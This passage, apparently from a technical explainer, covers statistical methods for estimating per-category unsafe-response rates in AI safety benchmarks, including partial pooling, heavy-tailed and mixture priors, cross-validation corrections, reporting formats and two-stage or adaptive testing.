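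For a safety benchmark, a limit of one standard error would raise the pooled estimate for the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20 from 30% to about 39%, and leave the estimate for a leaf with 5 in 20 unchanged. But it would also lower the estimate for a leaf with no unsafe responses from 5% to about 1%, so a leaf that got a perfect score by luck would again look very safe. A tester could apply the limit only where pooling lowers an estimate, but then the estimates would be too high on average.

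### Heavy-tailed distributions

Another option is to change the distribution that the multilevel model assumes for the true rates. Suppose a direct estimate y has normal sampling noise with variance d, and f is the density of such estimates across all leaves. The pooled estimate is then

pooled estimate = y + d × (slope of log f at y)

This is known as Tweedie's formula. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, the slope is −(y − m)/(τ² + d), which gives the usual shrinkage formula and a pull that grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. A Student t distribution has heavier tails, so it allows more leaves to lie far from the rest. Far from the centre, its density falls roughly as 1 divided by the distance to the power ν + 1, where ν is a number called the degrees of freedom. The pull is then about

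d × (ν + 1) / (y − m)

which gets smaller as the distance grows. With ν = 4, a leaf 10 standard errors from the mean would move by only about half a standard error.

The table shows how much the assumed distribution matters for leaves with 20 prompts. The normal and Student t distributions are defined on log-odds and have the same centre and scale as Beta(2, 18) after conversion to log-odds.

| Assumed distribution of true rates | Estimate for 1 unsafe in 20 | Estimate for 5 in 20 | Estimate for 10 in 20 |
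|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | 7.5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Normal on log odds | 7% | 19% | 37% |
| Student t on log odds, ν = 4 | 7% | 19% | 43% |
| 90% Beta(2, 18), 10% uniform | 7.5% | 18% | 46% |
| None (direct estimate) | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The estimates differ little for leaf categories with 1 or 5 unsafe responses, but by as much as 16 percentage points for those with 10. The nested logistic model, which uses a normal distribution on log odds, pulls a high failure rate down less than the beta-binomial model does, even without heavy tails. It implies that about 1 leaf in 130 has a true rate above 40%, while Beta(2, 18) implies about 1 in 1,200.

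#### Ordinary and exceptional leaves

The fourth row of the table is a mixture, which assumes that leaves come in two types. Ordinary leaves, 90% of the total, have true rates that follow Beta(2, 18). The other 10% are exceptional, and their true rates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. The multilevel model uses each leaf's results to estimate the probability that it is exceptional.

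1. An ordinary leaf has a 0.13% chance of giving exactly 10 unsafe responses in 20. An exceptional leaf has a 4.8% chance, because a uniform distribution makes all 21 possible counts equally likely.
2. Multiplying by the shares of the two types gives 0.9 × 0.13% = 0.12% and 0.1 × 4.8% = 0.48%.
3. The probability that the leaf is exceptional is therefore 0.48/(0.12 + 0.48), or about 80%.
4. The estimate would be 30% if the leaf were ordinary and 50% if it were exceptional, so the weighted average is about 46%.

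The probability that the leaf's true rate is above 40% rises from 0.09 to about 0.68. A leaf with 1 unsafe response in 20 has only a 0.02 probability of being exceptional, so its estimate stays at 7.5%.

The next table compares the mixture with the two earlier methods, again for leaves with 20 prompts and a threshold of 25%.

| True unsafe rate | Typical error: direct | Typical error: Beta(2, 18) | Typical error: mixture | Chance of a flag: direct | Chance of a flag: Beta(2, 18) | Chance of a flag: mixture |
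|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 points | 3.4 points | 3.6 points | 1% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10.2 points | 11.2 points | 11.2 points | 58% | 11% | 39% |
| 40% | 11.0 points | 16.0 points | 13.9 points | 87% | 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 11.2 points | 20.8 points | 14.2 points | 98% | 75% | 94% |

The mixture keeps nearly all the gain for ordinary leaves and removes about two thirds of the extra error for a leaf at 50%. It does not reduce the typical error for a leaf at 30%, because its results are usually ones an ordinary leaf could also give. The mixture flags more of these leaves only because its estimate passes 25% at 7 unsafe responses, compared with 9 for Beta(2, 18). If all 314 leaves in a benchmark had a true rate of 10%, the mixture would raise 0.7 false alarms on average, compared with 3.5 for direct estimates.

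Like ordinary pooling, the mixture does not change the order of leaves that have the same number of prompts and the same parent mean.

The main difficulty is choosing the share of exceptional leaves. If the share were 1% instead of 10%, the estimate for the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20 would be 35% instead of 46%. The multilevel model can estimate the share from the data if there are many exceptional leaves. But if only one leaf in 314 is exceptional, the estimated share will probably be 1 in 314 or less. That would raise the leaf's estimate only from 30% to about 32%, so testers who worry about a single hidden failure have to set the share themselves.

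#### Exchangeable and non-exchangeable subgroups

Cancer researchers use the same idea when they test a drug on several types of tumour at once. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues proposed the EXNEX (exchangeable and non-exchangeable) model in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (2016). The model gives each tumour type some probability of sharing a common distribution with the others. Otherwise, it treats that type as unrelated and uses a separate, weak prior for it. The dynamic borrowing that Best and colleagues described also mixes two priors in this way.

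The probability can differ between groups, so a safety tester could use what they know about each leaf. For example, they could set it at 90% for leaves on familiar topics and at 50% for a new leaf that developers may not have covered in safety training. With 5 unsafe responses in 20, the pooled estimate would be 18% for a familiar leaf and 22% for the new one.

The test raises the new leaf's probability of being exchangeable only from 50% to 51%, so the result depends heavily on the starting probability the tester chose. Testers should record the reason for each choice before seeing the results, because otherwise they could adjust the probabilities until a leaf looks acceptable.

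### Simulated trials with one subgroup that did not benefit

The horseshoe is a popular heavy-tailed prior for cases where most groups are similar and a few are very different. It gives each group its own variance:

effect of group k ~ Normal(0, τ² × λₖ²)

Here τ sets the typical amount of variation for all groups, and λₖ lets one group vary more than the others. Each λₖ has a very heavy-tailed half-Cauchy distribution. The shrinkage weight on a group's own data is τ²λₖ²/(τ²λₖ² + d), so it differs between groups. When τ² equals d, the prior distribution of this weight has a horseshoe shape, with peaks near 0 and 1. Most groups are pulled almost completely to the average, and a few are hardly pulled at all.

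Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) tested the horseshoe in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*. They simulated 1,000 clinical trials of a lymphoma treatment, each with 1,000 patients. The patients fell into 25 overlapping subgroups, defined by traits such as age or risk level, and each subgroup contained between 15% and 80% of the patients. In one scenario, the treatment reduced the rate of disease progression or death by about a third in most subgroups but had no effect in one subgroup with 30% of the patients. The researchers checked how often each method gave this subgroup the worst estimate.

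The standard estimates, which use only each subgroup's own patients, identified it in 51% of trials. The horseshoe identified it in 65%, and ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared effects, in only 20%.

A later study makes it unlikely that heavy tails are essential, despite the ridge result. A ridge penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with a fixed variance, whereas Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, tested normal priors whose variance had its own prior. They used the same scenario and a second simulation, based on trials for an inflammatory disease, in which the treatment had almost no effect in one of 15 subgroups.

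| Method | Correct subgroup, lymphoma simulation | Correct subgroup, inflammatory disease simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard estimates | 51% | 70% |
| Normal prior, separate model for each patient characteristic | 63–67% | 77–79% |
| Same, adjusted for all the characteristics | not reported | 87–89% |
| Normal prior, one model for all subgroups | 62% | 87% |
| Horseshoe prior, one model for all subgroups | 65% | 89–90% |

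The ranges cover different settings of the priors. A normal prior did almost as well as the horseshoe in the lymphoma simulation, and some of the separate normal models did slightly better. The poor ridge result therefore probably comes from how that method set the amount of shrinkage, using a single penalty chosen by cross-validation. In the second simulation, most of the horseshoe's apparent advantage over the separate normal models disappeared when those models also adjusted for all the patient characteristics.

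The horseshoe's advantage also disappeared when many subgroups differed. In a scenario with strong variation across most of the 25 subgroups, its average error on the log hazard scale was 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the single normal model. The horseshoe is designed for a few large exceptions, and this scenario had many moderate ones.

Shrinkage helped identify the worst subgroup partly because the subgroups differed in size, and it pulls the noisy estimates of small subgroups toward the mean most strongly. A safety benchmark in which every leaf has 20 prompts and the same parent mean would not get this benefit. Its leaves also do not overlap, unlike the subgroups in these trials.

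#### Correct ranking, wrong size

A model can find the right subgroup and still estimate its result incorrectly. In the lymphoma simulation, the true hazard ratio in the subgroup without any benefit was 1.00, meaning treated and untreated patients had the same rate of progression or death. The horseshoe estimates were typically around 0.79 to 0.83, so the treatment still appeared to help. Complete pooling gave about 0.68, so the horseshoe removed only about half of its error. The horseshoe's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 73% to 81% of trials.

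Wolbers and colleagues also found that this bias increased as they added more patient characteristics that did not influence the treatment's effect. The same could happen in a safety benchmark if designers added many leaves that the AI model handles well, because the multilevel model would then include more evidence that leaves are usually alike.

Wolbers and colleagues (2026) applied their methods to GALLIUM, the real lymphoma trial on which the simulation was based. Patients in the lowest risk group had a hazard ratio of 1.17, which suggests harm, but there were only 40 events and the 95% interval was 0.63 to 2.19. Depending on the settings, the horseshoe gave estimates of 0.68 to 0.75 and the separate normal models gave 0.72 to 0.89. With so few events, even the heavy-tailed horseshoe prior pulled the estimate strongly towards the overall result. The true effect in this group is unknown,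 so the trial can't show which estimate was best.

### Better targets for exceptional leaves

A multilevel model can also use covariates or extra taxonomy levels to pull each leaf category's estimate towards a better target. This helped more than plain pooling in the phi-4 experiment, and it removed most of the error for small hospitals.

Covariates can make a new failure harder to see, though. In the earlier example, covariates that explained three quarters of the variance between leaves reduced the weight on a leaf's own data from 50% to 20%, which is like adding 80 imaginary prompts instead of 20. If earlier AI models had an unsafe rate of 10% in a leaf and the new AI model gives 10 unsafe responses in 20, the pooled estimate is (8 + 10)/100, or 18%, compared with 30% without the covariates.

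Combining covariates with a mixture avoids this problem. If 90% of leaves are close to their predicted rates and 10% could have any rate, the estimate for this leaf is about 49%. Good covariates narrow the range of expected results, so an unexpected result is stronger evidence that the leaf is exceptional. A leaf with the predicted 2 unsafe responses in 20 would still get an estimate of about 10%.

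Extra taxonomy levels help when several leaves fail for the same reason. If an AI model often fails on requests about prescription drugs, grouping those leaves under their own parent shrinks their estimates toward a higher average. An extra level adds little when only one leaf is exceptional, because a parent with a single leaf still borrows from the rest of the benchmark. Testers should choose these groups before seeing the results. Otherwise they could group leaves because they had the worst results, and the group's high average would partly reflect chance.

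### Restoring the spread of the estimates

Constrained Bayes moves the pooled estimates apart until their spread, which is normally too narrow, matches the estimated spread of the true rates. In the simple normal model, this means using the square root of the shrinkage weight:

constrained estimate = parent mean + √w × (direct estimate − parent mean)

With w = 0.5, the constrained estimate for the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20 is 10% + 0.71 × 40%, or about 38%. If the 314 leaves of a benchmark follow Beta(2, 18), about 10 of them have true rates above 25%. About 8 leaves would have constrained estimates above 25%, compared with fewer than 2 for ordinary pooled estimates and 17 for direct ones. The typical error is 5.0 points for constrained estimates, 4.6 for ordinary pooled estimates and 6.5 for direct ones.

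Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, looked for one set of estimates that could be used to estimate each group's value, rank the groups and show how the values are distributed. Their method first estimates the distribution of true rates from all the groups. It then ranks the groups by their expected rank and gives each one the matching value from the distribution. If the true rates of the 314 leaves follow Beta(2, 18), the highest-ranked leaf gets an estimate of about 38%, roughly the rate that the worst of 314 leaves would typically have.

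These methods estimate more accurately how many leaves have high rates, but they don't identify those leaves more accurately. An ordinary leaf that ranks first by chance also gets a high estimate, so the estimates are more useful for charting the whole benchmark than for making a decision about one leaf.

### Intervals that do not assume a normal distribution

The usual interval for a pooled estimate assumes that the true rates follow a particular distribution, often a normal one. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2022) develops a wider interval that does not need this assumption. It is centred on the same pooled estimate but allows for the worst-case distribution of true rates with the same variance.

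The pooled estimate's bias is (1 − w) times the distance between the leaf's true rate and the parent mean. The between-leaf variance limits the average size of this bias, but not how it is distributed among leaves. The method therefore finds the distribution that would make the most intervals miss the true rate, then widens the intervals until at least 95% contain it even in that case.

When half the weight is on a leaf's own data, the robust interval is only modestly wider than the usual pooled one. If the direct estimate has a standard error of 6.5 points, its 95% interval extends 12.8 points on each side, compared with 9.1 for the usual pooled interval and about 10.7 for the robust one. At this weight, the average coverage of the usual interval could fall to about 93%. It could fall to about 85% when the weight on the leaf's own data is only 10%, so the robust adjustment matters most when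 pooling is strong.

The 95% guarantee again holds only on average over all leaves, so a robust interval can still miss an exceptional one. For the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20, the robust interval in this example would run from about 19% to 41%, which would exclude a true rate of 50%. Testers who need a reliable interval for one leaf should use one based only on that leaf's data, such as the Wilson interval.

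### Reporting a range of results

All of these methods depend on choices that 20 prompts are too few to settle. Testers can run the analysis with many priors instead of one and report the range of results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called HIP-LLM that does this.

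HIP-LLM divides an AI model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The success rates of the subdomains in one domain follow a shared beta distribution:

success rate ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

Here μ is the average success rate and ν is the number of imaginary tasks, which sets the strength of pooling. Both have their own priors, and the user gives a range for each parameter of those priors instead of a single value. For example, someone might believe that the average success rate is between 80% and 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. The software computes results for many combinations of values within the ranges and reports the lowest and highest.

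The method also assumes that domains are independent, so a failure in coding does not change the estimate for law. It treats each task as an independent trial in a new session, which excludes long conversations and many agent tasks. To compute an overall success rate, it needs weights for how often users make each kind of request, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that such data are often unavailable.

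A simulation test of HIP-LLM used data with a true overall success rate of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 tasks in each of four subdomains. When the weights came from data set sizes instead of actual use, the median estimates under different priors ranged only from 57.1% to 57.5%. The range did not include the true rate because the estimates all used the same data and the same incorrect weights. A narrow range therefore shows that the result depends little on the priors tried, but the result can still be wrong for other reasons.

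For small harm categories, the range would be much wider. If the parent mean is 10% and the prior counts as 10 to 40 imaginary prompts, the estimate for the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20 ranges from 23% to 37%. The mixture described above gives 46%, which is outside that range. HIP-LLM varies the parameters of its beta distribution but doesn't try other types of distribution, so testers looking for hidden failures should include at least one heavy-tailed distribution among the priors they compare.

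## How should pooled rates be checked, reported and followed up with more tests?

Different priors and models can give the same leaf very different estimates, so testers need a way to choose between them. They usually use cross-validation, which hides part of the data, fits each model to the rest and measures how well it predicts the hidden part. This is a flawed check for leaf rates because the hidden data provide only a direct estimate of the true unsafe rate from a few prompts, and that estimate is often noisier than the model's estimate it is meant to check.

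### Cross-validation with a noisy target

Suppose a tester randomly splits each leaf's 20 prompts into five folds of 4 and compares each fold's unsafe rate with a pooled estimate from the other 16 prompts. A rate from 4 prompts can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In the Beta(2, 18) example, its typical error is 14.6 points and the pooled estimate's is 4.9, so most of the gap between them is noise in the 4-prompt rate.

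Two recent papers correct for this noise. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, start from the naive score, which is the average squared gap over the folds, and adjust it:

adjusted score = naive score − variance of the held-out rates + 2 × covariance of the held-out rates and the estimates fitted without them

Both terms come from comparing the folds. The variance removes noise in the held-out rates. The covariance is usually negative because when one fold happens to contain most of a leaf's unsafe responses, the other folds contain few. This widens the gaps.

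The adjusted score still has a bias. The five held-out rates always average to the leaf's direct estimate, so if the 20 prompts were an unlucky sample, every fold inherits the bad luck and the differences between folds do not reveal it. The adjusted score therefore favours estimates that stay close to the direct one. Kawano and colleagues remove most of this bias with another correction:

debiased score = adjusted score − d + 2 × covariance of the direct estimate and the estimate being checked

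Here d is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. If the tester checks the direct estimate itself, the covariance is d, so the correction adds d. If the estimate uses none of the leaf's own data, the covariance is zero, so the correction subtracts d. For a pooled estimate, the covariance is about w × d, where w is the shrinkage weight.

The table shows each score's expected value in the Beta(2, 18) example, with square roots taken to put the scores in percentage points.

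| | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True typical error with 16 prompts | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Naive score | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| Adjusted score | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Debiased score | 7.3 | 5.3 |

The naive score ranks the two estimates correctly but makes both look much less accurate than they are, while the adjusted score ranks them in the wrong order. Dong and Li compute a limit on the remaining bias and treat a comparison as inconclusive if the scores differ by less than that limit. In this example the limit is about eight times the difference, so their procedure would not choose either estimate.

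Kawano and colleagues tested the debiased score on PRISM, a data set of users' ratings of conversations, where they knew the true average for each of 63 domains. Each method used the same number of ratings to choose among seven estimators. Two of the methods split the ratings into separate samples for fitting and checking.

| Method of checking | True error of the chosen estimator (points on a 100-point scale) | Reported error divided by true error |
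|---|---|---|
| Debiased score | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Separate samples, 50% and 50% | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Separate samples, 80% and 20% | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Choosing an estimator by naive cross-validation worked as well as choosing by the debiased score, because noise in the held-out averages adds about the same amount to every estimator's score. But a team that relied on the naive error would think its estimates were four times less accurate than they were, and might pay for data it did not need. Under Dong and Li's procedure, every comparison in this test was inconclusive.

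The factor of 1.07 is an average over 100 samples, and a single sample can be further off. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues examined in detail, the debiased score ranked all seven estimators correctly but estimated the best one's error at 1.1 points, when its long-run error was 1.5. Their domains also had about 108 ratings each. For leaves with no unsafe responses, testers would again need to compute d from a predicted rate.

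Testers who have only published rates, not individual results, can check a model by data thinning, which splits each rate into independent parts for fitting and checking. The method requires normally distributed estimates with known sampling variances. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) finds that the method's results become much noisier as the part used for fitting approaches the whole, and that no single split is always best.

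#### Leaving out a whole leaf

A popular shortcut leaves out all the data from one leaf and predicts its rate from the other leaves. This measures how well a model would do for a leaf with no prompts, so it penalises excessive pooling too little. Dong and Li simulated 50 surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's 10 provinces, and one of their models had a prior that forced almost complete pooling. That model had the largest true error, but it looked best in all 50 surveys when they left out whole provinces, and in none when they used the adjusted score.

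### A good average with one bad leaf

Averaging a score over all leaves can hide a failure on one leaf, even if the score is accurate. Suppose the true rates of 313 leaves follow a Beta(2, 18) distribution and one more leaf has a true rate of 50%. The pooled estimate for that leaf has a typical error of about 21 percentage points, but including the leaf raises the typical error over all 314 leaves only from 4.6 to 4.8 points.

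Scores for single areas can show more than an overall score. When Dong and Li compared two standard models on Zambia's real 2024 survey, the overall result was inconclusive. But in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy, the difference between the models was larger than the limit, showing that one model had pulled the estimates too far towards the average. These provinces had far more data than a leaf with 20 prompts, whose own score would usually be too noisy to use.

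#### Is this result surprising?

A posterior predictive check tests whether the model fits a single leaf. The tester draws many possible true rates from the leaf's posterior distribution, simulates 20 responses at each rate, and counts how often the simulated leaf has at least as many unsafe responses as the real one. If this almost never happens, the model does not fit the leaf.

An ordinary posterior predictive check uses the leaf's data twice, first to fit the model and then to check it. For the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20, the posterior is Beta(12, 28), which has already shifted towards the observed result. About 9% of simulated leaves have 10 or more unsafe responses, so the check does not flag the leaf. A cross-validated check predicts the leaf from the other leaves alone, using Beta(2, 18), and 10 or more unsafe responses occur in only 0.2% of simulations.

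*Comment* (2008), a reply in a discussion of how to check hierarchical models, shows the same contrast in a data set with five groups. The ordinary checks found nothing wrong, while every cross-validated check detected that the fifth group did not fit. Ordinary checks are still the most widely used, according to *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025). Refitting the model without each leaf in turn can be slow, but *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (Ferkingstad, Held and Rue, 2017) describes an approximation that finds conflicting groups quickly.

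*Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008), the paper discussed in *Comment*, warns that testing every group creates many chances for a false alarm. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 314 leaves below 5% would mean flagging a leaf with 20 prompts only if at least 13 responses were unsafe.

The check is much more sensitive when the other leaves are alike. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 6.5, a leaf would show 10 or more unsafe responses only about once in 40,000 times. Pooling is also strongest in that case, so the check is most sensitive where pooling is most likely to hide an unusual leaf. Testers can use it to choose which leaves to test again, but a small probability doesn't prove a failure.

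### What a report should show

Readers need the direct rates to see how much each pooled rate depends on other leaves. They also need the pooled rates, which make them less likely to mistake noise for real differences between leaves. The table gives both for four leaves. All the pooled rates assume a Beta(2, 18) prior.

| Unsafe responses / prompts | Direct rate (95% Wilson interval) | Pooled rate (95% interval) | Weight on the leaf's own data | Probability that the true rate is above 25% |
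|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 20 | 0% (0–16%) | 5% (1–13%) | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 5 / 20 | 25% (11–47%) | 17.5% (8–31%) | 50% | 11% |
| 10 / 20 | 50% (30–70%) | 30% (17–45%) | 50% | 75% |
| 50 / 200 | 25% (20–31%) | 23.6% (18–29%) | 91% | 31% |

The second and fourth leaves have the same direct rate, and their prompt counts and weights explain why their pooled rates differ. In the third row, the direct rate lies outside the pooled interval, so the conclusion depends on the model. A report should also name the prior and give the probabilities under at least one heavy-tailed alternative, such as the mixture from the previous section.

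The right figure depends on what the reader will do with it:

- To describe a leaf, the pooled rate is usually the best single guess, provided that the direct rate and prompt count are next to it.
- To rank leaves of different sizes, the probability of exceeding a limit works better than the direct rate. A leaf with 6 unsafe responses in 20 has a higher direct rate than one with 50 in 200, but a lower probability of exceeding 25% (21% against 31%).
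- To decide whether to act, a team should compare that probability with the cost-based threshold described earlier, and set the threshold before seeing the results.

Reports should also state whether the 95% coverage of their intervals holds for every leaf or, as with pooled intervals, only on average. *Measuring uncertainty associated with model-based small area estimators*, from Statistics Canada's journal, studies how to estimate the error of a single area's estimate, treating the area's true value as fixed.

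### Running more prompts instead

One objection to partial pooling is that a tester can quickly send an AI model more prompts, whereas a survey office cannot easily interview another thousand people in Wyoming. With enough prompts, direct estimates are accurate, easy to explain and free of assumptions about sibling categories.

Based on the standard error, a leaf needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h² independent prompts for a 95% interval of ±h around a rate p. At a rate of 10%, this gives the following figures.

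| Width of the interval | Prompts per leaf | Prompts for 314 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | about 11,000 |
| ±5 points | 138 | about 43,000 |
| ±3 points | 384 | about 121,000 |

Pooling reduces these numbers only modestly. The Beta(2, 18) distribution counts as 20 imaginary prompts, so a team that needs an interval of ±5 points in every leaf would still have to run about 118 real prompts per leaf, 14% fewer than without pooling.

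The objection is strongest when a language model can grade the responses. At the price Kawano and colleagues paid for their AI judge, grading 43,000 responses would cost about four dollars, plus the cost of running the model under test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review.

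If a person graded 43,000 responses at one minute each, the work would take about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks, and questions that need specialists could take much longer. Running 43,000 agent tasks of an hour each would take almost five years in sequence, although testers could run many of them at once. Someone also has to write the prompts, and a benchmark with 43,000 prompts would be more than seven times as large as AIR-Bench 2024.

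Adding prompts also does not reduce grading errors. Dobi and colleagues found that these errors often affect day-to-day results more than sampling error does. When they do, the money is better spent on improving the grader's instructions and on human checks.

### Testing in two stages

A team can avoid most of the cost by running a few prompts in every leaf and many more in the leaves that look bad. Suppose the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20 gets 80 new prompts. The table shows three possible results, again using the Beta(2, 18) distribution.

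| Unsafe responses to the 80 new prompts | Direct rate, all 100 prompts | Pooled rate | Probability that the true rate is above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| 24 | 34% | 30% | 89% |
| 40 | 50% | 43% | over 99.9% |

If 40 of the new responses are unsafe, the pooled rate rises from 30% to (2 + 50)/120, or 43%, because the leaf's own data now get 83% of the weight. The probability that the true rate is above 40% rises from 9% to 77%. The prior now has little effect on the estimate, so the new prompts resolve uncertainty that choosing a different model could not.

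In the earlier example, 32 of the 314 leaves had 5 or more unsafe responses. Giving each of them 80 new prompts would take about 2,600 prompts and bring the whole test to about 8,900, a fifth of the 43,000 needed to test every leaf with equal precision. On average, this would still miss 2.7 of the 9.7 real failures, because those leaves had 4 or fewer unsafe responses in the first stage. Testing a few randomly chosen leaves from the rest would show how common such misses are.

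The first-stage results of the chosen leaves are biased upwards because the tester chose them for being high. A leaf with a true rate of 10% that shows 6 or more unsafe responses in its first 20 prompts will average about 14% over all 100 prompts, but 10% over the 80 new ones. A tester who wants a direct estimate should therefore use only the new prompts. A multilevel model can use all the data if it includes the leaves that the tester did not choose, but how well it corrects for the high first-stage results depends on its prior.

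#### How to divide the second stage

Survey statisticians often use Neyman allocation, which gives each group a share of the sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which covers auditing language model outputs, does this in two stages. It first samples 10 outputs from each group and estimates the group's rate as (count + ½)/(10 + 1), so that a group with identical results does not get a standard deviation of zero. It then uses the estimated standard deviations to allocate the remaining budget. If two groups are the same size, one with 5 errors in 10 would get about 2.4 times as many new checks as one with none.

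Neyman allocation minimises the error of one overall rate, but a team looking for bad leaves needs accurate rates for individual leaves. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) minimises the largest error among all the items a judge scores. The equivalent for leaves is to aim for the same standard error everywhere by making the number of prompts proportional to p(1 − p). A leaf with a rate of 50% would then get 2.8 times as many prompts as one at 10%.

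Either rule can allocate tests badly when the first stage is small. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than dividing the sample equally. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) simulated comparisons between AI models with a first stage that screens types of prompt and a second that concentrates on the most promising ones. Two stages detected more real differences than one when the differences were concentrated in a few types of prompt, and fewer when they were spread thinly over many. By analogy, two stages would suit a search for a few bad leaves, but an even spread of prompts would be better for an AI model that is slightly too permissive everywhere.

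### Adaptive testing

Some methods decide after every result what to test next. Factorized Active Querying, by Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, does this for benchmarks that many earlier AI models have already taken:

1. It uses the earlier results to describe each question, and each AI model, by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up gives the log odds that the AI model answers the question correctly.
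2. For a new AI model, it starts from the average of the earlier ones and gives every question a chance of selection. Questions have a higher chance if the answer is hard to predict or would teach the method more about the new model.
3. After each answer, it updates the new model's list and the selection chances.
4. It estimates accuracy with a formula like that of prediction-powered inference, except that it divides each prediction error by the question's chance of selection.

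Because these chances are known, poor predictions widen the intervals but do not bias the estimate. In tests on about 2,200 newer AI models, the method's intervals were as narrow as those from random samples up to five times as large, and about 95% of the method's intervals contained the true accuracy. Wu and colleagues expect no gain over random sampling without earlier results or another source of predictions.

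Wu and colleagues' method estimates one overall accuracy, so a safety team would have to adapt it to estimate a rate for each leaf. The method would also tend to avoid prompts that earlier AI models always handled safely, where a new failure would be hardest to predict. To protect the overall estimate, it gives every question a minimum chance of being selected, typically 5% of its chance under random sampling. That minimum could still leave a small leaf with almost no prompts, so a safety test should also set a minimum number of prompts for each leaf.

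Adaptive testing can also produce overconfident estimates when the statistical model is wrong. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compared two AI judges on 100 responses, choosing at each step which response to have judged again. With a flexible statistical model, adaptive testing needed 81% to 88% less budget than even testing to reach the same accuracy. A second statistical model fitted one judge badly because that judge's scores for some responses clustered at both ends of the scale. Adaptive testing concentrated on those responses, and the second model's 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13% to 23% of runs.

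### Monitoring real use

Pinterest's system is an example of testing with large, continuous samples. For each content policy, Dobi and colleagues estimate prevalence, the share of views on a given day that went to content breaking the policy. Representative configurations label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and the system samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by that score. It then gives the riskier items less weight in the estimate to correct for oversampling them. In production, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

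Sampling too heavily from high-risk items widens the intervals. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed them by about 46%, but using the score's fourth power made them 2.9 times wider than that, because a few items then carried most of the weight.

The system pools over time rather than over categories. Its alerts use seven-day averages, which reduces the standard error by a factor of about 2.6 if the daily errors are independent. Dobi and colleagues report that the smallest change it can reliably detect between two weeks is 5% to 6.5% of the average. Pooling over time can also hide failures. A 30% rise that lasts one day raises the weekly average by about 4%, which the system would often miss.

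The dashboards show each estimate with its 95% interval, the effective sample size and the share of violations in the sample. When an alert fires, the team has the language model relabel the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to human experts. The team accepts the rise as real only after these checks, because labelling errors for rare harms mostly push the estimate up.
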